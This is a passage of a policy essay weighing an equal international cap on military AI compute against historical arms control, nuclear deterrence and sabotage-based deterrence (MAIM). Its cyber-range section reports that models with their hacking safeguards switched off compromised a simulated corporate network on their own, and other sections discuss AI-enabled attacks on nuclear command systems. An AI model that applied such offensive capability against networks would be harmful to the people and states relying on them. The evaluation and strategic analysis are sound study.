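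The United States also promised not to build new fortifications or naval facilities in the Pacific west of Hawaii. An American fleet would have needed bases in Guam and the Philippines to fight near Japan, so the five-to-three ratio was probably closer to equality there. Hone (1979), in *The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy*, describes the treaty's aim as leaving each country strong enough to defend itself but too unsure of victory to risk war.

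The United States might never have built the lead it gave up. Its economy was in recession, voters disliked military spending, and Congress was slow to build even the ships the treaty allowed. By 1927 the navy had laid down only two of the eight large cruisers Congress had authorised in 1924. A leader loses less by accepting parity if it would not have paid for its lead anyway.

Competition shifted to cruisers because the treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit their number. By 1927 Britain was building thirteen of the largest permitted type, and Japan was building or planning eight. At a conference in Geneva that year, the Americans proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. The British, who had long trade routes to patrol, wanted seventy or more cruisers, which an American admiral, Hilary Jones, estimated would total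 600,000 tons. The talks failed, and by February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised. The three powers agreed on limits for cruisers in the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

The limits also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers, which hastened the development of the ships that later displaced battleships. Most countries had already filled their battleship allowance but had hardly used their separate carrier allowance, and the treaty let them convert some unfinished hulls into carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as capital ships.

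Rivals also disputed the units of measurement. At Geneva the British revealed that they had measured their battleships in a different kind of ton, and that the fleet came to about 604,000 tons by the treaty's standard. Braisted puts the resulting ratio closer to 6:5:3. When negotiators later looked for a "yardstick" to compare cruisers, Jones valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch one because the smaller gun fired faster. He thought a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60% of a new one, while the General Board said 50%. Governments that counted compute in H100-equivalents would have similar arguments about memory and ageing chips.

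The US Navy's General Board never accepted that equal tonnage meant equal sea power, because Britain had more bases and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. Civilian data centres would create the same problem for an equal ceiling on military compute.

Secret building of capital ships was not much of a problem, because they took years to build, mostly in the open, and each country could rely on spies and newspapers to track them. Coe and Vaynman found that the British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about numbers of ships. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because civilian factories could quickly turn to military production and only intrusive inspection could have checked them. Britain opposed such inspection, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know. The powers limited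 their capital ships but not their aircraft or armies, as the theory predicts.

The theory does not explain why Japan left, since Japan could see that its rivals were complying. Japanese opponents of the treaty had always resented the inferior ratio, and they gained influence as Japan expanded into China. In 1934, three years after invading Manchuria, Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval agreements. It demanded an equal ceiling in the talks that followed, and Britain and the United States refused. By then Japan had a more ambitious government, which would not tolerate the ratio that a cautious one had accepted in 1922. The notice at least gave the other powers a long warning. Japan laid down two big new carriers in 1937 and 1938, and the US Congress authorised another American carrier in 1938.

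### Missiles, then warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union tried several ways of limiting strategic nuclear forces, meaning the missiles and bombers that could reach each other's territory. These are the main limits in four of their agreements:

| Agreement | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 missile launchers on land, up to 710 at sea | About 1,600 on land, up to 950 at sea |
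| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | The same |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | The same |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | The same |

An earlier American proposal, in 1964, would have frozen both arsenals at their existing size. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections it required and disliked staying behind in numbers. American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. By 1972, satellites had made inspections unnecessary, and the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in launchers. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman explain that the SALT I negotiators limited launchers because American satellites could reliably count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

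The Nixon administration could accept fewer launchers because the United States was ahead in areas that SALT I did not limit. It had many more long-range bombers, and it had begun to deploy MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can strike separate targets. SALT I also came with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses that treaty to show that governments often want one agreement to bring disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side.

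Unequal numbers were harder to defend at home. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not limit the United States to levels below the Soviet Union's. SALT II accordingly gave both sides the same total. The Senate never ratified it, although both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. Jackson's objection had some strategic basis, since Soviet missiles were larger, but counting only launchers ignored the American advantages. An American president who accepted equal compute might face a similar objection from senators who saw only the loss of a sevenfold lead.

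Meanwhile, the United States kept its 1,000 Minuteman silos during the 1970s but put three-warhead missiles in 550 of them, which raised the number of warheads in the silos from 1,000 to 2,100 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union did the same with its own, larger missiles from the middle of the decade, and each country's total of strategic warheads at least doubled between 1970 and 1980. A limit on chips would similarly encourage countries to get more from each chip.

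The United States had left MIRVs out of SALT I partly to protect its lead in them, which lasted about five years. Afterwards, American planners worried that Soviet MIRVs could destroy American missile silos in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the negotiations, said he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs. A state that exempts a technology from limits to protect its lead could face a similar threat once its rival catches up.

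### Cuts under inspection

To limit warheads or mobile missiles, the two countries needed inspectors on the ground. They worked out how to admit them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles that were easy to move and hide. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret plants, so the final treaty allowed narrower access. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman treat this as their best evidence that careful procedures can overcome the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

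START I applied on-site inspection to the main strategic forces. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits and combined inspections with regular exchanges of data. The drop in the warhead limit from 6,000 to 1,550 somewhat overstates the reduction, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Still, both countries made deep cuts while keeping forces that could retaliate, and neither had to give up a large lead or trust the other's word.

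New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. His complaint may have been partly an excuse, but it illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections that Russia had considered safe in peacetime looked dangerous when the United States was arming its enemy.

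New START could be extended only once, for five years, and the two governments did so in 2021. Some experts had wanted a shorter extension, tied to talks on weapons that the treaty did not cover, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. RFE/RL (2026) quotes one of them, Thomas DiNanno, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026".

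In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) note that Cold War agreements were easier because only two superpowers had to agree. Once China mattered too, equality between Washington and Moscow was no longer enough. China refused to join the talks, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. An AI agreement could also start with two main parties, but a third party with a large amount of compute could upset it in the same way.

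The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not agree on any limits. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump described the obstacle before the meeting. He said that China answers requests to stop building by asking whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons, and that "it's a hard thing to do". Washington would face much the same request over military compute.

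### A secret programme under a ban

The closest precedent for hidden AI development is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing such weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

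Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western intelligence learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the convention opened for signature.

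This case fits Coe and Vaynman's theory awkwardly. Intelligence agencies could not reliably detect violations, so under the theory an agreement is possible only if neither side is much tempted to cheat. American officials thought that was true, because nuclear weapons already gave them a stronger deterrent and they saw little military use for disease. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. But the Soviet government valued biological weapons more highly than American officials did. Washington had misjudged *G*, and the convention gave it no way to discover the mistake.

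The trade-off arose again once the violation was known. Coe and Vaynman's appendix cites the historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that in 1991 the United States, which had just discovered this huge deception, still opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme from foreign inspectors.

Detection also has to lead to a response. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a sceptical American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement and the diplomacy around it (NIPP 2026). After Sverdlovsk, the United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach but stayed in the convention and did not restart its own programme. It could do this because its nuclear forces were intact.

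The comparison with Soviet biological weapons needs care mainly because secret AI development might leave the other side much less time to restore its position. A hidden stock of anthrax could kill a great many people, but it could not stop the United States from retaliating, so a discovery after nearly two decades still came in time. A covert AI system could also start work at once, for instance by finding flaws in a rival's networks or speeding up the research that produces its successor, whereas biological weapons did nothing for the Soviet Union while they sat in storage.

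Large AI data centres should be easier to detect than biological weapons laboratories, which can look like vaccine plants from the outside, though inspectors might still miss smaller stocks of chips. But when the United States gave up biological weapons, it kept the nuclear weapons it would have used to answer a biological attack. An equal ceiling on military compute would leave it no comparable separate reserve of compute.

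## Why did nuclear deterrence hold, and what does secret AI development lack?

After giving up biological weapons, the United States kept nuclear missiles as part of a second-strike force, one that could survive a first attack and retaliate. If such a force protects a state against a rival's AI, the leader can give up its lead in compute and stay fairly safe. This works only if the rival believes that an AI attack would bring retaliation and the force can survive whatever advanced AI can do to it.

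### What nuclear deterrence depended on

Mutual deterrence between nuclear powers rested on five conditions. Secret AI development meets few of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Secret AI development |
|---|---|---|
| The victim can see an attack and identify the attacker | Satellites detect launches, and forensic work can trace a bomb | A cyberattack may have no clear author |
| A retaliatory force survives | Submarines, mobile launchers and silos are hard to destroy together | Large data centres are easy targets, though nuclear forces would remain |
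| Each side knows what the other has | Tests, satellites and treaty counts reveal it | The builder may hide both the system and its abilities |
| Both sides recognise the line | Nuclear use or invasion crosses it | No single event marks the point where a lead becomes dangerous |
| Technology changes slowly | Each side has years to repair a weakness | Abilities can change greatly from one model to the next |

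Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that an aggressor holds back only if it thinks others might catch it. They work at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and fear that AI will help states mount cyberattacks of unknown origin or release diseases that are slow to show symptoms. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that a large bombing raid would be obvious but sabotage or assassination might stay secret, which weakens any threat of punishment. However, an attacker that wanted territory or a change of policy would have to demand it, and so reveal its identity.

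A state that loses its data centres in a surprise attack may be unable to retaliate with AI, but it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons if it has them. James Fearon, in the same collection, gives the example of North Korea. It has a tiny economy and only 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, a nuclear power could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade.

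Nuclear threats work less well when the stakes are smaller. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government could plausibly accept a high risk of nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly over stolen files or a rival's training run.

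AI development also has no clear line that a state could defend with such threats. Generous and colleagues suggest that a capability lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, yet nobody knows what governments' red lines are or how a state would respond to a strike on its AI infrastructure. A state cannot easily threaten war over AI that improves a little every week, though some strategists propose threatening sabotage instead.

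The slow pace of military technology gave nuclear powers time to fix their weaknesses. The United States formally began building the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. A decade of research would then produce as much progress as a century at the old rate. Undersea sensing would pass the level once expected at the end of the submarines' service before the navy had deployed the last of the twelve.

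The tenfold rate is only an assumption, but AI has already produced jumps of that size in some fields. Generous and colleagues calculate that at the pace of 1994 to 2016, biologists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold does. But protein researchers had plenty of data and a clear test of success. Researchers working on submarine detection have much less data, and any sensors they design still have to be built and deployed.

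Luck also helped nuclear deterrence hold, even with all five conditions roughly in place. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack in 1983. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported a malfunction.

### Hiding a submarine and hiding a capability

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but has not yet told anyone about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to explain why a secret weapon makes a poor deterrent. The machine would have ensured retaliation, but it could not deter attackers who did not know it existed.

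Missile submarines avoid this problem because navies keep only their positions secret. A rival knows that the submarines exist and roughly what they carry, so it expects retaliation. It cannot prevent that retaliation because it cannot find the submarines. A hidden AI programme conceals the capability itself, so the rival has no reason to be cautious or prepare, which suits a state planning a surprise attack.

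Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but some may not, and Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them. According to East German intelligence, the Americans later developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. They kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

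States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that they are more likely to do so when the capability is not unique and the rival may struggle to counter it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, for instance, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures.

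By this rule, a state that used AI to find flaws in a rival's networks would hide them, since the rival could repair any flaw it learned about. The state could safely announce how many chips it had, because the rival could not quickly build as many. But under an equal cap, chips above the limit would be proof of cheating, so a state that kept them would have to hide them too and could not use them openly to deter anyone.

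Concealment also distorts bargaining. *Conceal or Reveal?* notes that if a state hides its strength, its adversaries will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". A hidden advance in AI could open the gap between power and benefits that Powell links to war, with only one side aware of it. The other side might then refuse demands it would have accepted had it known how weak it was.

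A state can sometimes show that it has a capability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. A state with advanced AI might try the same approach by briefly disabling a rival's system without causing harm, though the rival would then search its networks for the flaw that was exploited.

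A secret weakness in a nuclear force does not have to lead to war. For some years the United States tracked Soviet submarines, which made them a less secure deterrent than Soviet leaders thought. The United States did not attack, and if it had, it would still have faced Soviet missiles on land.

### How a lead in AI might disarm a nuclear power

To escape retaliation, an attacker has to deal with every part of the other side's force at once. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things it must do together and argues that a large lead in AI could make them affordable:

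| Requirement | What a lead in AI might contribute |
|---|---|
| Defeat launch on warning, the policy of firing before enemy warheads land | Cyberattacks that delay or confuse the warning, combined with missiles that arrive within minutes |
| Find and sink the missile submarines | Radar and laser satellites to detect them, and underwater drones to follow them |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites |
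| Destroy the silos | Fast missiles accurate enough to score direct hits |
| Stop any missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons | Small, accurate warheads that would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions |

The argument depends on the relative cost of missiles and interceptors. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always build more than the defence can afford to stop. Pimpale imagines AI cutting the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the lagging state still pays $1 million per missile, which would make defence cheaper than attack.

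Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor in this example down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but the reversal Pimpale describes needs a hundredfold cut.

Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, make even a tenfold cost cut look optimistic. Production and launch operations account for 31–51% of their spending, and research, sales and administration for the rest. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require removing between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production costs. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive because of the skilled work behind them. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain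 parts worth only a few thousand dollars. This is a fair point, but metal, fuel and test sites will still cost money.

The submarines are probably the hardest part. In certain conditions, satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's wake, and in clear weather lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Both methods give a submarine's position only momentarily. To track the submarines continuously, the attacker would need underwater drones that could follow each one on their own, and drones still have trouble operating without human control.

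An invented example shows how demanding the task is. Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. The attacker then has about a 60% chance of sinking all ten. If one survives and fires a hundred warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, it has about a 37% chance of stopping them all. This assumes each success is independent. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine would improve the attacker's odds, and a flaw common to all its interceptors would worsen them.

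### Fearon's reply

Fearon's most persuasive objection is that no leader could know these percentages. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps and a huge amount of equipment to work as intended on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. AI could improve the simulations, but a leader who relied on them would be staking major cities on a forecast that officials could not verify.

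Fearon applies the objection to superintelligence too, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, but does not assume that such AI could do anything imaginable. Fearon accepts that there might be no defence against AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. Short of that, physics, missing information and the unpredictability of complex events would still limit what AI could do. For instance, an outside observer could not predict a commander's route if the commander chose it by tossing a coin in private.

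The defender can also make its launchers harder to find by dispersing them, varying their movements and building decoys, and it may use AI to do so. Fearon relies on Edward Geist, who argues that the attacker may be unable to combine data from so many sensors into one reliable picture, however good its computers. Geist's argument is strongest against an attacker that seeks certainty. An approximate solution might be enough, but one that missed a single submarine would still be a disaster.

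States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences by travelling long distances under water. A frightened state might smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. It might also move its submarines to large lakes that enemy submarine hunters cannot enter, such as Lake Qinghai for China or Lake Superior for the United States. These responses support Fearon's claim that a determined state can preserve its ability to retaliate. Several would also make the world more dangerous, particularly hiding bombs in foreign cities, and Fearon concedes that trying to restore deterrence could cause risky arms races.

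Pimpale is more convincing on silos and mobile launchers. Silos cannot move, missiles are becoming more accurate, and a mobile launcher is easy to destroy once the attacker knows where it is. Fearon is more convincing on submarines and missile defence, where the attacker needs nearly perfect results from systems that do not yet exist. Pimpale's point about the nuclear taboo is the weakest. Some leaders might accept tens of thousands of deaths, but they could not rely on that estimate if a few of the victim's missiles survived.

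Most of Pimpale's plan would also be hard to keep secret. The lagging state would see radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would probably have years to respond. Pimpale worries that the lagging state would lose the resulting arms race because each addition to its arsenal would cost more than the attacker would spend to counter it. That danger comes from a large, visible lead. A state that develops AI in secret gains little from it until it builds something visible, with one important exception.

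The exception is an attack on command systems, the computers and communications that carry warnings and launch orders. A state could prepare one without launching any satellites. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks and give crews printed tables of random codes. Some links still have to use radio, and Fearon merely expects that clever ways to secure them exist. Isolation doesn't fully protect a system either, since the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no direct internet connection.

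Fearon's second answer is stronger. The victim could repair a disabled command system, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happened. Pimpale, who is more worried overall, also thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system outright. A secret cyberattack might therefore give an attacker some hours, which would help only if the attacker already had a way to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in that time.

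### What the cyber-range results add

Fearon's confidence in secure command systems depends on how fast attackers improve, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence on that on 1 December 2026. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than its earlier tests and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while the two newer models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

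The fastest run in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first time any model succeeded against a simulated small, weakly defended company network.

The result is less informative about a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions of the models. No security team was watching the network to interrupt the attack, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A nuclear command system would have guards, specialised equipment and few or no connections to outside networks. AISI's test is therefore weak evidence that AI could break into one.

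It is much better evidence of how quickly an ability can appear. A government that had judged its networks by GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been badly wrong about the next version. All-or-nothing tests can exaggerate such jumps, because a model that improves modestly may suddenly complete the last step of a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, found a more gradual change between the same two models:

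| Difficulty of target | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates at least doubled at the first three levels, but neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Nuclear command systems presumably belong with the elite targets, so this result would somewhat reassure a military planner, though perhaps not for long, given how Zero Energy fell.

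Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, but for now they seem slower to benefit. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Martin also reports that software makers have been issuing fixes at record rates and that no comparable rise in attacks has appeared. Armed forces may struggle more than software companies, because they have to test every change to a system that must never fail.

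### Fear can weaken deterrence before AI does

Leaders act on what they believe about their forces, and they may lose confidence in a deterrent that still works. Horowitz argues that states will take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems if they doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. A government with such doubts might let software judge whether an attack is under way, or shorten the time officials have to question a warning. Petrov was able to dismiss a false warning in 1983 only because he had both the time and the authority to question it.

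Horowitz admits there is little evidence yet, because states have only begun to integrate AI into nuclear systems. The argument also depends on timing. People tend to overestimate new technology at first and underestimate it later, so fears of a disarming strike could peak long before anyone could carry one out. Fearon expects a premeditated attack to remain unlikely, but thinks each side might fear that the other would strike first in an intense crisis.

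An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, goes further and argues that the race for very advanced AI has already replaced mutual deterrence with an incentive to pre-empt. Each government would rather deploy an unsafe system than let its rival deploy one first. This reasoning holds if the winner gains nearly unlimited power over the loser. If Fearon is right that the loser could still destroy the winner's cities, winning is worth much less, and governments have less reason to risk deploying an unsafe system. But a government that privately agrees with the Lowy essay rather than Fearon will race anyway.

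### What insecure retaliation does to the exchange

If both sides can reliably retaliate, the leader can accept parity without risking conquest, though it gives up some influence. It also gives up a lead in AI that could decide smaller conflicts in which neither side would use nuclear weapons. Fearon mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of a war. The leader also gains less from the ceiling when both sides can retaliate, because the threat of retaliation already makes the worst kind of war unlikely.

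If states cannot be sure they could retaliate after an attack, a lead in military AI becomes more valuable, because the leader may be able to disarm its rival or prevent its rival from disarming it. That gives the leader a stronger reason to refuse a limit on compute. But the total amount of military compute also becomes more dangerous, since frightened governments may build larger arsenals and prepare to fire sooner, and this gives the leader a stronger reason to sign.

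To show how these effects compete, we can add a weight for the importance of relative power to the earlier model of share and risk. The table below uses the same 10-to-1 case, with *r* = 1 and *L* = 5. A weight of 1 would give the original requirement of about 8 points. The weights and risks are again invented.

| Situation | Weight on power | Risk per unit of compute | Cut in risk needed | Cut the ceiling delivers |
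|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is secure | 0.25 | 0.5% | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Insecurity only makes the lead more valuable | 2 | 0.5% | 16.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Insecurity only makes compute more dangerous | 0.25 | 2% | 2.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Insecurity does both | 2 | 2% | 16.4 points | 16.0 points |

The leader should sign in the first and third cases and refuse in the second. When both effects operate, the benefit of limiting total compute and the loss from giving up the lead almost cancel out, so a small change in either assumption would reverse the decision. The failure of deterrence therefore doesn't by itself favour a ceiling. Supporters of a ceiling have to show that this failure increases the danger from total compute more than it increases the value of being ahead.

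Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty protecting the lagging state's deterrent, because only the lagging state would gain from it. But a rival that expects to lose its deterrent may put its missiles on higher alert, attack satellites or strike the leader's chip industry, as Pimpale also predicts. The leader has some interest in preventing these responses. An equal ceiling would reassure the rival by removing the lead in compute that a disarming strike would probably require. It would reassure the former leader only if the rival could not hide enough chips to gain such a lead itself.

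## Could threats to sabotage data centres take the place of nuclear deterrence?

A state that has accepted an equal ceiling cannot count on nuclear weapons to stop a rival's secret training run, because few governments would risk nuclear war over one. It might instead threaten to sabotage the data centres used for the run. If such threats worked, the leader might not need to accept the ceiling. It could keep its ten units of compute, and the rival could still feel fairly safe because it could stop the leader from using them to gain dominance.

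In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

### Sabotage before success

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would rely on prevention. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and so has less reason to start. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that MAIM therefore does not have to meet two of the conditions for nuclear deterrence. The saboteur needs no second-strike force, and the victim need not know who attacked, because the risk of losing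 the project can deter it anyway. The other three conditions still apply, so rivals have to see what a project can do, recognise a point at which to act, and have enough time to do so.

Sabotage can range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate gradually, so that limited sabotage warns the rival and leaves time to negotiate. They also want governments to discuss in advance which projects they could not tolerate, inspect each other's data centres, and avoid hardening them in ways that would alarm others. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says governments that favour MAIM could also build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a worried rival could use a cyberattack instead of a missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty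 of 1972 limited defences against retaliation for similar reasons.

The 2025 paper predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and says that MAIM already describes their situation. It also recommends that states prepare for such sabotage in an orderly way. Even if the prediction is right, the recommendation could be wrong, for instance if these preparations made governments more willing to attack on poor evidence.

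### Three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the prediction into three premises and gives a probability for each. This version assumes the United States is in the lead, but the same logic would apply if China were.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
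| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and the result would be 51% if each premise had an 80% chance and 13% if each had a 50% chance. The researcher's figures imply a 17% chance that China's sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down. In that case, the two countries would already be fighting over AI without having settled anything.

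### Would the rival see the danger in time?

China has less to fear from an American project if it can stay close behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China has trailed by only months and could probably steal a model it could not build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could suddenly grow during an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI systems doing all the research that produces their successors. China's shortage of chips strengthens their answer, since a stolen model is less useful to a country that can run only a few copies.

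Even if a large lead is possible, China might not anticipate it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could put a project underground or spread it over many sites. A rival that found the building might still misjudge what the AI inside could do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury, and that security at most laboratories is lax. They add that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't make the deterrent reliable, because a government that can't judge a rival's progress may sabotage harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could follow American research closely without becoming alarmed.

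MAIM also seems to work best when AI advances at an intermediate speed, because a very fast advance would take China by surprise and a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years and say that states could agree on earlier warning signs if those projections proved wrong.

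### Would it attack?

The lack of a clear line is as much a problem for threats of sabotage as for nuclear threats. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threat.

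The cyberattack comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, whereas laboratories could approach full automation through many small changes. A government that had tolerated the earlier changes would find it hard to explain why the latest one justified an attack. Early sabotage could show the rival where the line was, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only after the two states had begun attacking each other.

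China also has to consider how the United States would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be riskier still. According to Delaney's IAPS review, the United States apparently could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile was non-nuclear. American threats could therefore deter China from carrying out the sabotage that is supposed to hold back American AI projects.

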